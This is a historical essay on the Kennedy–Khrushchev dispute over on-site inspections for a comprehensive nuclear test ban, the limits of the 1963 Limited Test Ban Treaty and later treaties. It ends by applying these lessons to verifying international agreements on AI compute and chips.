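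In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, Macmillan urged Kennedy to find a way to settle at about five inspections. He thought an ordinary person would find it almost inconceivable that the two governments could not bridge the gap between seven and three. He also noticed that whenever they came close to an agreement, somebody produced a new scientific theory, such as Albert Latter's argument about muffling tests in a large cavity.

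Macmillan calculated the odds of catching a single secret test among 25 unidentified events a year as nearly one in four with seven inspections, one in five with five, and one in nine with three. His figures are roughly right for the chance of visiting the site, but he did not allow for visits that failed to find proof. He thought the real deterrent was the risk of exposure, which would embarrass the Soviets in front of the world and lose them the benefits of an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which he wanted to negotiate alongside the test ban. Such an agreement would help to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

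He suggested letting the Americans carry unused inspections over to later years. But he was wary of simply having the negotiators in Geneva offer five. If Khrushchev refused, he told Kennedy, it "would be very bad politically for you, although not so much for me." He preferred to send Harriman or Robert Kennedy to find out privately whether Khrushchev would settle, or to hold a summit.

Kennedy did not rule out a lower number in his reply, but he had several reasons not to offer one. He feared that a sudden offer might provoke a refusal, and he did not want to agree on a number before he knew whether the two sides could settle the inspection procedures. He also assumed the Soviets already understood that the Americans were ready to negotiate and had not made their final offer. This assumption was risky, since Khrushchev was complaining that Kennedy had made no concessions.

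Kennedy was more receptive to changing the form of the quota, and would accept either a total for several years or an annual quota from which a country could borrow inspections. The eight non-aligned countries in Geneva were considering a similar plan. Some of them wanted it to include a range of numbers, but American and British diplomats were trying to talk them out of this. A compromise figure from neutral countries would have been awkward for Kennedy to refuse, but it might have let him lower his demand without appearing to give in to Khrushchev.

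Domestic politics made an open offer even less attractive. Rusk told the Principals in April that some opponents thought the United States had been trying too hard to get an agreement. He wanted the administration to keep its existing position. McNamara also thought that too much public discussion was hardening opposition in Congress. A public offer of five would have given the critics another concession to attack, with little prospect of a treaty in return. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy would consider six or even five only if the two sides agreed on inspection arrangements, which fits his letter to Macmillan.

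### The June meetings

On 13 June, three days after Kennedy announced the Moscow talks, senior officials met to prepare for them. By then some Pentagon officials wanted to drop the comprehensive ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, the Pentagon preferred an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Barber, who had thought six to eight inspections satisfactory in February, strongly supported such an agreement as a way to move the government away from the comprehensive ban. The senior officials spent more time on this proposal than on any other.

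Kennedy met his advisers again on 21 June. Foster told him that the best British scientists still considered on-site inspections necessary, so Britain disagreed with Washington only about the number. Kennedy then asked for a summary of what the Soviets could accomplish with five to seven years of secret underground testing. According to Seaborg's diary, McNamara admitted that the American government had no agreed paper on the subject. Penney had written a British paper concluding that such tests could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon official who had led its study of detection the previous summer, said that the answer depended on what "strategic balance" meant.

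Foster also asked whether Harriman should propose a limit on the number and size of underground tests. Bundy said that Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman on the Joint Committee, favoured this and that it had political appeal. Such a limit would have partly met the Joint Chiefs' demand for legal small tests, but the treaty would no longer have been a comprehensive ban.

### A technical figure or a figure for the Senate

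American officials had good seismological reasons to want more than one or two inspections, but those reasons did not require exactly seven. Seven inspections would have covered 28 per cent of the 25 events that Macmillan assumed, 12 per cent of McNamara's 60 and 5 per cent of the Air Force's 150. The old rule of inspecting one event in five would have required only five inspections for Macmillan's 25.

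Most civilian officials who favoured a treaty thought that six to ten inspections would deter a significant series of tests. Foster and McNamara were both willing to accept six, so the reasons for staying at seven were mainly political. Kennedy had already come down from twenty, he wanted a Soviet concession in return, and a further cut would have been hard to defend in Congress.

The Senate only partly explains the figure of seven, though. In 1961 some congressional leaders had considered twenty essential, and the administration had since gone far below that. The Joint Chiefs had never approved fewer than twelve and opposed the treaty for other reasons as well, so Kennedy would probably have lost little of their support by accepting five. He might have lost senators who were still undecided, but nobody had counted how many would vote for a treaty with seven inspections and against one with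 five.

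## What the limited treaty left out, and whether a full ban was within reach

After signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere but kept testing underground for almost thirty years. From 1964 until their last tests, they set off about 1,200 nuclear explosions, roughly twice as many as before 1964. A comprehensive ban would have prevented nearly all of these if it had lasted.

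### The tests that continued

The table gives the usual public counts from 1964 onwards. Counts differ slightly, partly because some tests involved more than one explosion.

| Country | Underground tests | Atmospheric tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 683 | 0 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 494 | 0 | 1990 |
| Britain | 22 | 0 | 1991 |
| France | About 155 | 46 | 1996 |
| China | 22 | 23 | 1996 |

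France and China never signed the treaty. The National Security Archive counts 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, but that total seems to include four that took place in Algeria before the treaty.

Underground tests were enough to develop most kinds of new weapon, as American officers had expected. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) wrote that designers could use explosions below three kilotons to develop small battlefield weapons and lighter primaries. Primaries are the fission bombs that set off two-stage thermonuclear warheads, such as those on the Minuteman missile. With explosions of up to ten kilotons, designers could develop most primaries completely.

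Both superpowers later used underground tests to develop warheads compact enough that one missile could carry several and strike a separate target with each. The United States deployed the first such land-based missile, Minuteman III, in 1970, and the Soviets followed a few years later. In 1971 the Americans tested the warhead of their Spartan anti-missile rocket under Amchitka, in the Aleutian Islands. The warhead's yield was almost five megatons, more than 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

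McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, predicted on 2 July that an effective test ban would freeze nuclear weapons in their present state. He allowed for modest refinements in the laboratory and for secret tests too small to detect. He thought a freeze would hurt the United States because the Soviets would keep their lead in the heaviest weapons, those with yields of 13 to 100 megatons.

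McCone's prediction fairly describes what the world lost when the comprehensive ban failed, but a freeze on designs would not have limited the number of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union could have kept building warheads they had already tested and putting them on better missiles. The Soviet stockpile grew about tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s, and a test ban alone would not have prevented most of that growth. It would probably have delayed or prevented the lightest warheads, making it harder to fit many warheads on one missile.

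### The Joint Chiefs' price

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963) explains why they supported the limited treaty after opposing a comprehensive one. They began with four criteria for accepting any limited ban:

1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important technical advantage that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming.
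2. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously affect the military balance.
3. The United States must be able to withdraw without much delay or difficulty.
4. If the treaty did not fully meet the first two criteria, it must bring advantages elsewhere to make up for this.

The treaty did not fully meet the first criterion. The Joint Chiefs thought that the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons and that the Americans could not catch up without atmospheric tests. But they did not consider the largest weapons important, and they hoped the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing. They also judged that any progress the Soviets made by cheating would have only a minor effect on the overall balance.

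They then asked for four safeguards to reduce the remaining risks:

- a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- facilities for a prompt return to atmospheric testing;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Carl Kaysen, who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later called this a "high price", according to the National Security Archive. The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Under it, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests until Congress ended the programme in 1993, but never used them for such a test.

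The first safeguard did more to shape the arms race. The Office of the Historian records that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted. The treaty came with a commitment to vigorous underground testing, which a comprehensive ban would have forbidden.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised that the underground programme also had a drawback for the Americans. They believed the United States was probably ahead in small tactical weapons, and expected that the Soviets could close the gap by testing underground. A comprehensive ban would have protected the lead, at least against tests large enough to detect. McNamara had made much the same argument to Kennedy a year earlier. The Joint Chiefs answered that catching up would cost the Soviets a great deal of money. This was true, but the Americans would have to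 spend money as well.

### Less fallout, and less pressure for more

The treaty did what most of the public had wanted. Before the 1958 moratorium, the three signatories had been exploding almost 40 weapons a year in the atmosphere. From 1964 to 1980, France and China together exploded about four a year, and nobody has tested in the atmosphere since. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen by more than nine-tenths by 2000.

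Small doses of radiation matter when they reach whole populations. A tentative American government study from 2001, cited by the National Security Archive, estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody can say how many deaths the treaty prevented, because that depends on how many more open-air tests the three countries would have held without it. Kennedy's promise in June not to be the first to resume such tests might have kept their number low, but it would have lapsed as soon as another country tested, as China did in October 1964.

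A comprehensive ban would have reduced fallout only slightly more than the limited treaty did. According to the National Security Archive (2013), American and Soviet underground tests after 1963 sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed international borders. It was unclear whether these leaks broke the treaty, and neither government was eager to accuse the other in public. But the leaks were small compared with the fallout from open-air tests, and the main sources of new fallout were France and China, which would probably have stayed outside a comprehensive treaty too.

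The limited treaty therefore secured almost all the health benefit but gave up most of the arms control. It also made arms control harder to achieve later. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. At the time, an Iraqi delegate told a United Nations committee that continued underground testing could largely cancel the treaty's gains by reviving the arms race and the danger of more countries getting the bomb.

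### Whether a full ban would have slowed the spread of the bomb

Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear powers came from a memorandum that McNamara sent him in February 1963. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces its main estimates. McNamara thought that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He estimated that Canada would need one to two years to reach a first test if it chose to build a bomb, Sweden and Israel two to three, and India four to five. But of the countries without a bomb, he considered only China highly motivated to build one.

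In February 1963, McNamara called a test ban "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for keeping the number of nuclear countries small. Lavoy connects the remark with the limited treaty, while the National Security Archive takes it to mean a comprehensive ban. The Archive is probably right, since the Americans were still negotiating for a comprehensive ban at the time.

Foster's disarmament agency was more doubtful. In a paper of 13 February, summarised by the National Security Archive, it concluded that a test ban would not by itself be much of an obstacle to new nuclear powers. The agency thought a ban would be useful mainly because it would improve the chances of other measures against the spread of weapons. It also mistakenly hoped that a ban would put pressure on France and China to stop testing early.

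The technical case for a ban was sound but limited. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two simple bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion. A country was unlikely to stockpile an original design without testing it, except under unusual pressure, and it would need tests to make warheads small enough for advanced missiles. A comprehensive ban would therefore seriously restrict weapons development in any country that signed it.

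But a country determined to have a few simple bombs could build them without testing. South Africa built six air-deliverable weapons, which it later dismantled, and never openly tested one. Israel has not openly tested a weapon either.

The countries most determined to test were also the least likely to sign. The CIA expected China to refuse even an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and doubted that France or Israel would join one. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that China denounced the limited treaty as an attempt to keep a monopoly of nuclear weapons. China proposed a world conference to abolish the weapons altogether, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. A comprehensive test ban would not have met China's objection, because it would have left the existing arsenals in place. China tested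 its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

France also refused to sign. Kennedy wrote to President Charles de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French tests in the three forbidden environments unnecessary. De Gaulle replied that he could not accept help that came with conditions on how France used its weapons. A comprehensive ban would have required France to give up underground tests too, so it would have been even less likely to sign one.

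A full ban might have made the most difference in India. India joined the limited treaty, which allowed underground tests, and conducted its first nuclear explosion underground in May 1974. To conduct that test under a comprehensive treaty, India would have had to stay out of the treaty, withdraw from it or violate it. In November 1964, a month after the Chinese test, Foster proposed renewing the effort for a comprehensive ban, partly because of how it might affect decisions in India, Israel and Sweden, according to a history published by ACDA, the agency he directed.

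The Indian example is open to a serious objection. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful, and the American draft of August 1962 had left room for peaceful explosions. Seaborg still wanted such an exception for Plowshare in June 1963, and it would have let India claim that its test was allowed.

A comprehensive ban could also have discouraged proliferation indirectly, by showing that the superpowers accepted limits on themselves. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported to President Lyndon Johnson in January 1965, thought other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons forever if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. India later rejected the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without the bomb, which supports the committee's view. But Sweden, Japan, West Germany, Canada, Italy and Australia stayed non-nuclear while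 the superpowers tested hundreds of weapons. At most, a full ban could plausibly have delayed India's bomb, and perhaps Pakistan's after it.

### Five inspections, or three

For a comprehensive treaty to succeed, the two sides had to agree on both the number of inspections and how inspectors would work. The Senate also had to consent, and the treaty then had to remain in force after China began testing nuclear weapons.

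According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle at five inspections in the January 1963 talks, but the Soviets were interested only in two or three. James Goodby, an American official who took part, gave a similar account in an interview published by ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections. He said the Americans thought that "maybe we could do five" if the Soviets would explain what inspectors could do. The Soviets would not discuss it and stayed at three.

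Neither account mentions a firm offer of five inspections from Foster, so Khrushchev may never have had to answer one. Such an offer would have had the best chance of acceptance before the letters became public, but Khrushchev would still have had to go back to the colleagues he had told that three would be enough.

Kennedy could also have accepted three inspections. Khrushchev had offered two or three in writing in December, so a prompt acceptance would probably have settled the number. This is the strongest version of the argument that verification demands prevented a better agreement, because it does not require Moscow to have changed its position. The chance had probably gone by late April, when Khrushchev may already have been withdrawing the offer.

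### Procedures that both Moscow and the Pentagon would accept

An agreement on procedures was possible in early 1963 because Khrushchev had already accepted several of the American terms. The remaining questions, such as the size of the search area and the right to drill, were difficult but open to compromise.

But the Pentagon would also judge the result. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted inspectors to bring their own supplies and transport, and to be able to stay for perhaps six months. They would accept a closed defence site only if it was very small, or if inspectors could get close enough to tell whether a test had taken place. They wrote that anything larger was "tantamount to a veto".

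Khrushchev wanted precautions against spying. Rules that made inspections less useful for spying risked making them less useful for finding tests, and any safeguard the Americans gave up in Moscow would have become an argument against the treaty in Washington. At the end of June, the Americans and British agreed to open the Moscow talks with the principle of inspection and protection against espionage, and to discuss the number of inspections later. The plan was reasonable, but Khrushchev would no longer discuss even the principle.

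### The Senate without an underground programme

Goodby recalled that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would approve a treaty with only three inspections. He thought the Senate was not very enthusiastic about a comprehensive ban in any case. Before Khrushchev's offer of December 1962, officials had asked important senators about a limited treaty, and most said it would be acceptable.

The Joint Chiefs would have been a greater obstacle to a comprehensive ban than they were to the limited treaty. On 22 June they had repeated their objections to a comprehensive ban, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). Kennedy won their support for the limited treaty partly by promising an aggressive underground testing programme, which a comprehensive ban would have forbidden.

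The Joint Chiefs could change their minds, however. In April they had argued that the United States needed to test in every environment, but by August they supported a treaty that banned testing in three of them. They wrote that they had deliberately set aside their earlier positions. Kennedy could have offered them the other three safeguards with a comprehensive ban, and the hope of dividing Moscow from Beijing would have applied to it as well. A comprehensive treaty would also have ended fallout, the benefit that made the limited treaty popular.

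Kennedy might therefore have won the vote with a strong campaign, but even the limited treaty passed with only 14 votes to spare. Goodby's doubts about three inspections and the Joint Chiefs' likely testimony make defeat more probable than approval. After rejecting one test ban, the Senate might have been slow to take up another, even one limited to the atmosphere.

### Whether the treaty would have survived the Chinese tests

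Officials in Washington expected Chinese tests to threaten a comprehensive ban. Foster's agency wanted a withdrawal clause so that the United States would not be bound by a treaty while China carried out an extensive test programme. It also suggested forbidding withdrawal for the first two or three years, which would give the French time to finish testing before the Chinese "really got started". The Joint Chiefs opposed such a delay and wanted a simple way to end the treaty if a country outside it tested.

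The limited treaty survived 23 Chinese atmospheric tests, but that is weak evidence that a comprehensive one would have lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to leave the limited treaty because they could respond to China by improving their own weapons through underground tests. Under a comprehensive ban, they could not have tested new designs while China developed new weapons.

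At first this would probably have been bearable. In 1963 the CIA thought that the only suitable Chinese reactor it knew of could make enough plutonium for no more than two small bombs a year, and it did not expect new nuclear powers to upset the global balance over the next decade. The treaty would have come under more strain in 1967, when China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June and the Johnson administration announced an anti-missile system in September, largely to defend against China. The system included the Spartan missile, whose warhead the United States tested on Amchitka. Under a full ban, a president who wanted Spartan would have had to deploy it with an untested warhead or leave the treaty.

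Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have been in office long to defend a comprehensive ban. Kennedy was killed in November 1963, and Khrushchev lost power two days before China's first nuclear test. The ban could still have lasted several years, and even a few years without tests would have delayed new warheads and given seismologists time to improve their methods.

### How likely a full ban was

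A full ban required an agreed number of inspections, workable procedures and Senate consent. If each had an even chance, the chance of getting all three would have been one in eight. These odds are only illustrative, though an even chance is generous for the Senate. The requirements also conflicted, because fewer inspections and softer procedures made Soviet agreement more likely but Senate consent less likely.

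People who took part mostly reached similar conclusions. National Security Archive editors, citing Kaysen's recollections, believe that other problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections. Goodby was convinced by early 1962 that the comprehensive ban would probably fail, so he proposed drafting a limited treaty alongside it. John Trattner, who covered the Geneva conference for the Voice of America, went further, thinking the Soviets had never wanted an effective ban. But the talks he covered collapsed before Khrushchev offered inspections in December 1962.

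By demanding more inspections, the United States therefore probably gave up a small chance of a much better treaty. The chance was best in the first weeks of 1963. It would have been larger if Kennedy had been able to accept three inspections, but he thought he could not, mainly because of the Senate.

### The later attempts

Negotiators returned to underground testing three times, and each attempt helps to show how much inspection had really stood in the way.

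In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. That was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and high enough not to constrain most weapons programmes. The treaty relied on national means of verification and an exchange of data about test sites, but neither country ratified it until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists replied that the Americans were overestimating Soviet yields because they allowed too little for the differences between the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada.

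The two governments settled the matter by letting each other's scientists measure an explosion at their test sites in 1988, and a protocol signed in 1990 provided for more such measurements. Moscow could accept foreign inspectors by then, but this was 25 years after the 1963 treaty and under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had decided that secrecy was harming the country.

The talks of 1977 to 1980 are better evidence about 1963, because they aimed at a comprehensive ban and involved the same three countries. The Soviets accepted ten sealed seismic stations on their territory, the number the Americans had demanded in February 1963 before lowering the demand to seven. The three countries also agreed on inspections without a quota. A country could request a visit, and the host could refuse if it gave reasons. This was close to the inspection by invitation that Kuznetsov had offered in 1962, and the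 Americans now thought it good enough.

They still did not reach a treaty. The American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs argued that they needed tests to be sure existing weapons still worked. President Jimmy Carter cut the proposed length of the ban to three years, partly to satisfy them. Britain refused to accept ten stations of its own, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended most hope of an agreement. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume the talks. The outcome suggests that settling the inspection dispute in 1963 would have exposed other objections to a ban, above all the wish to continue testing.

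The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came after the Cold War, when the main nuclear powers had stopped testing or were about to stop. It provided for a worldwide monitoring network and inspections without a quota, but the United States Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. It needed 67 votes to pass. Monitoring was far better than in 1963, but opponents still argued that the United States could not verify the ban, and that it might need tests to keep its weapons reliable. The vote followed party lines much more closely than the 1963 vote on the limited treaty, so it is weak evidence of how senators would have voted on a full ban in 1963.

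The treaty also cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have all ratified it, as the Acronym Institute explained before the Senate vote. In June 1999, 26 of them had not yet done so. Most of those 26 have since ratified. The remaining countries include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left nine of the 44 missing.

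Although the treaty has never entered into force, countries have mostly behaved as if it had. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and from then until the end of 2024 North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. The monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. Nobody has yet carried out an on-site inspection under the treaty.

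## What the dispute implies for agreements on AI

Some researchers want the United States, China and other countries to agree on limits for artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that advanced systems could help people make weapons or could escape human control. Governments that signed such an agreement would face the same problem as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Each would want proof that the others were complying but would not want foreigners to look closely at its own most valuable technology.

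### What AI researchers take from nuclear verification

Several of these researchers have looked to nuclear arms control for guidance, but mainly to treaties made after 1963. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failure, although very few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation under these systems. Baker counts the 1963 treaty as a test ban with a good record of compliance, apart from a suspicious event in 1979 that may have been a secret test, but does not discuss the dispute over whether to allow seven inspections or three.

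The later treaties are a more encouraging precedent. From 1987, three agreements let American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visit each other's missile bases, under annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. Moscow eventually accepted more visits than the seven Khrushchev had refused. But the inspectors went only to sites the host had declared, whereas a team investigating a tremor under a test ban could have gone almost anywhere. Under the last of these treaties, soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count how many a missile carried without seeing their design.

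Baker thought that verifying some AI treaties could become about as hard as tasks governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited verification system that they could strengthen later.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a system might contain. It starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips were accurate and permitted, and that there were no large undeclared uses.

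Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify agreements on AI, which they call layers. One uses security features inside AI chips, another uses devices that read the data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers could eventually work well, but that a determined government could probably get around them until engineers have done much more research.

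Other proposals start from the treaty instead of the instruments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft that would stop dangerous AI development worldwide. It borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and restricting research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They make verification central because the parties would not trust each other.

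### What outsiders can observe and what inspectors must see

Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in large data centres. These buildings are hard to hide, so most verification proposals focus on them and on the chips.

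The table compares such work with underground nuclear testing.

| | Underground tests in 1963 | Large-scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Tremors, on seismometers abroad | Large data centres, on satellite images; purchases of chips and other equipment |
| What instruments on site could add | Clearer seismic records, from sealed stations | Power use, and the data passing between chips |
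| What stays ambiguous | Whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion | Whether the chips are doing permitted or banned work |
| What an inspector must see | Radioactive debris, probably after drilling | That the declared chips are present and intact, and which models, data and code they ran |
| Secrets at risk | Military sites, and how few missiles the Soviets had | Model weights, algorithms, users' data and the locations of data centres |
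| How long the activity lasts | Less than a second, after long preparation | Usually months |
| What remains afterwards | Radioactive rock | Mainly records that the operator keeps |

The difference between detection and identification also matters for agreements on AI. A satellite can detect a data centre but cannot identify the work done inside. Power readings may show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, but Baker and colleagues consider these readings too coarse to distinguish permitted from banned training.

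*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends this objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but no equivalent measurement would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm. Scientists are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

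The objection is strong against rules about what a model can do, but weaker against rules about how much computing a developer may use, because inspectors can count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation for this reason. Ideally, an international body would approve a developer's argument that its system was safe, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify how this would work.

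A limit on computation would allow more capable AI systems over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The seismic magnitude limit that the Americans proposed in 1960 had a similar weakness, because explosions of the same magnitude could have very different yields.

A training run lasts long enough that inspectors could arrive while it was still under way. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would have much less to find than a team drilling for radioactive rock after a nuclear test, so they would need trustworthy records made during the run. A sealed recorder might therefore be more useful for AI than the black boxes of 1963 would have been for nuclear tests.

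Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI in at least one way, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector who saw a Soviet missile base could only report on it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors test models inside secure hardware that reveals only the result, such as a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried a version of this with the developer Anthropic and with OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions of this hardware.

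### An invented case: inspecting a hundred data centres

Suppose a country declares 100 large data centres and accepts a yearly quota of foreign inspections. It then secretly carries out a banned training run, either in one of these centres or spread across four. These numbers are invented.

The sampling formula for test ban inspections gives the chance of catching a banned training run if inspectors choose data centres at random and always find proof at a centre involved in the run. The last two rows of the table assume that satellite images and power readings have correctly ruled out 80 centres.

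| Centres on the list | Guilty centres | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 100 | 4 | 12% | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 51% | 85% | 100% |

Shortening the list of centres helps more than greatly increasing the inspection quota. If one centre on the list has carried out a banned run, cutting the list from 100 centres to 20 raises the chance that seven inspections will include that centre from 7 to 35 per cent. Increasing the quota to 20 while keeping the full list raises it only to 20 per cent. If inspectors recognised a banned run only half the time, seven visits to centres on the shorter list would have an 18 per cent chance of catching it. Inspectors would never catch a run in a centre the country had not declared, just as no quota could have caught a nuclear test too small for the instruments to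 detect.

Random sampling works much better inside a data centre. Baker suggests that inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips. If M of the N chips on the list are missing or altered, the number of chips they must check to have a probability p of finding at least one is about

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Suppose the list has 50,000 chips and the operator has moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. Checking 22 chips gives the inspectors a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If only 500 are gone, they must check 230, which a small team could still manage.

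Baker applied the formula to the whole world, using a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion chips. If a serious violation needed 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If it needed only 10,000, they would have to examine about 580,000. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine some 140,000 items a year when they take inventories.

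The number of visits allowed would therefore be a poor measure of an AI inspection system. A visit in which inspectors may check 200 chips and read sealed records is worth far more than one in which they see only the outside of locked cabinets.

### Deterrence instead of certainty

American officials never fully agreed on whether inspections had to catch nearly every secret test or only make cheating too risky. Practice in nuclear safeguards gives some support for using the lower standard for AI. The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a government might accept similar confidence in an AI agreement.

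Several imperfect methods can add up to a strong deterrent. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a violation, at least one would expose it 88 per cent of the time. But the methods may be less independent than they look, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat would look for the least protected route, so excellent checks on declared data centres would add little if nobody was looking for undeclared ones.

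Negotiators who aim to deter cheating still have to decide how much deterrence is enough. Washington failed to do this in 1963 because it had no agreed estimate of what the Soviets could gain from secret tests. Governments negotiating about AI would need to estimate what a country could gain from a banned training run before arguing over inspections. They would probably find this harder than Kennedy's advisers did, because nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do.

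Negotiators of an AI agreement should also ask how soon inspectors would discover a violation. The IAEA schedules inspections to detect missing nuclear material before anyone could make a bomb from it, usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. To catch a banned four-month training run before it ended, inspectors would have to check more often than every four months. The timetable the Americans proposed in 1963, under which up to 79 days could pass before the host had to reply, would be far too slow.

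### Procedures together with numbers

Rusk's question, "the number of what?", applies even more to AI. An inspection quota would be hard to judge without agreed procedures, since an inspection could mean anything from a walk through a building to a test of a secret model. Governments might accept many inspections of one kind and none of another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, suggests that AI agreements may require on-site inspections and access to both code and data centres.

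If negotiators discussed the procedures and the number of inspections together, they could trade one for the other. Foster missed a chance to do this when Tsarapkin asked what would make a lower quota possible. In the invented case, a country that allowed sensors in all its data centres might reasonably ask for fewer visits in return. If the sensors cut the list from 100 centres to 20, three visits would have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the centre that was breaking the agreement, compared with 7 per cent for seven visits without the sensors.

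The procedures should also cover inconclusive findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the suspicious side could first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, then demand closer checks or a temporary halt to some computers, and finally impose partial penalties. Foster's 1965 plan for nuclear inspections was a simpler version of this sequence. These steps would give a government options between ignoring an unusual power reading and accusing its rival of breaking the treaty.

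This advice has two difficulties. First, the Soviets refused to discuss procedures until they had a number, and a government that does not want an agreement can argue over technical details for years. Second, many of the procedures for AI do not exist yet, and negotiators could hardly settle procedures that nobody has tried. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists basic questions that still need research, including how an international body should make decisions, how countries should respond to violations, and how a cheat might defeat the checks.

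### Research before the negotiation

The scientific findings that most favored the test ban came late. The corrected earthquake count came out after the demand for many inspections had hardened, and the surface-wave method appeared only weeks before the Moscow talks. If this research had been available a few years earlier, the Americans might have opened by asking for fewer inspections.

The case for early work is even stronger for AI, because manufacturers cannot add most security features to chips they have already sold. A government that waits for a treaty may have to replace millions of chips or manage without those features. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone expected to ship up to two million chips of one model in 2024. Sensors and devices that read network traffic are easier to add later, but somebody still has to design them, build them and let experts try to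 break them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects for this.

Instruments outside the testing country eventually did most of the monitoring of nuclear tests. They are unlikely to be as useful for AI, since nothing detectable from outside a data centre shows what it is computing as clearly as seismic waves show an explosion. Governments would therefore have to accept foreign instruments on their own territory. Khrushchev was willing to do that even when he was angry about inspectors, so sealed devices might again be easier to accept than foreign staff. But the seismic stations he was willing to accept would have recorded ground movement, whereas a device in a data centre would sit close to a company's most valuable secrets.

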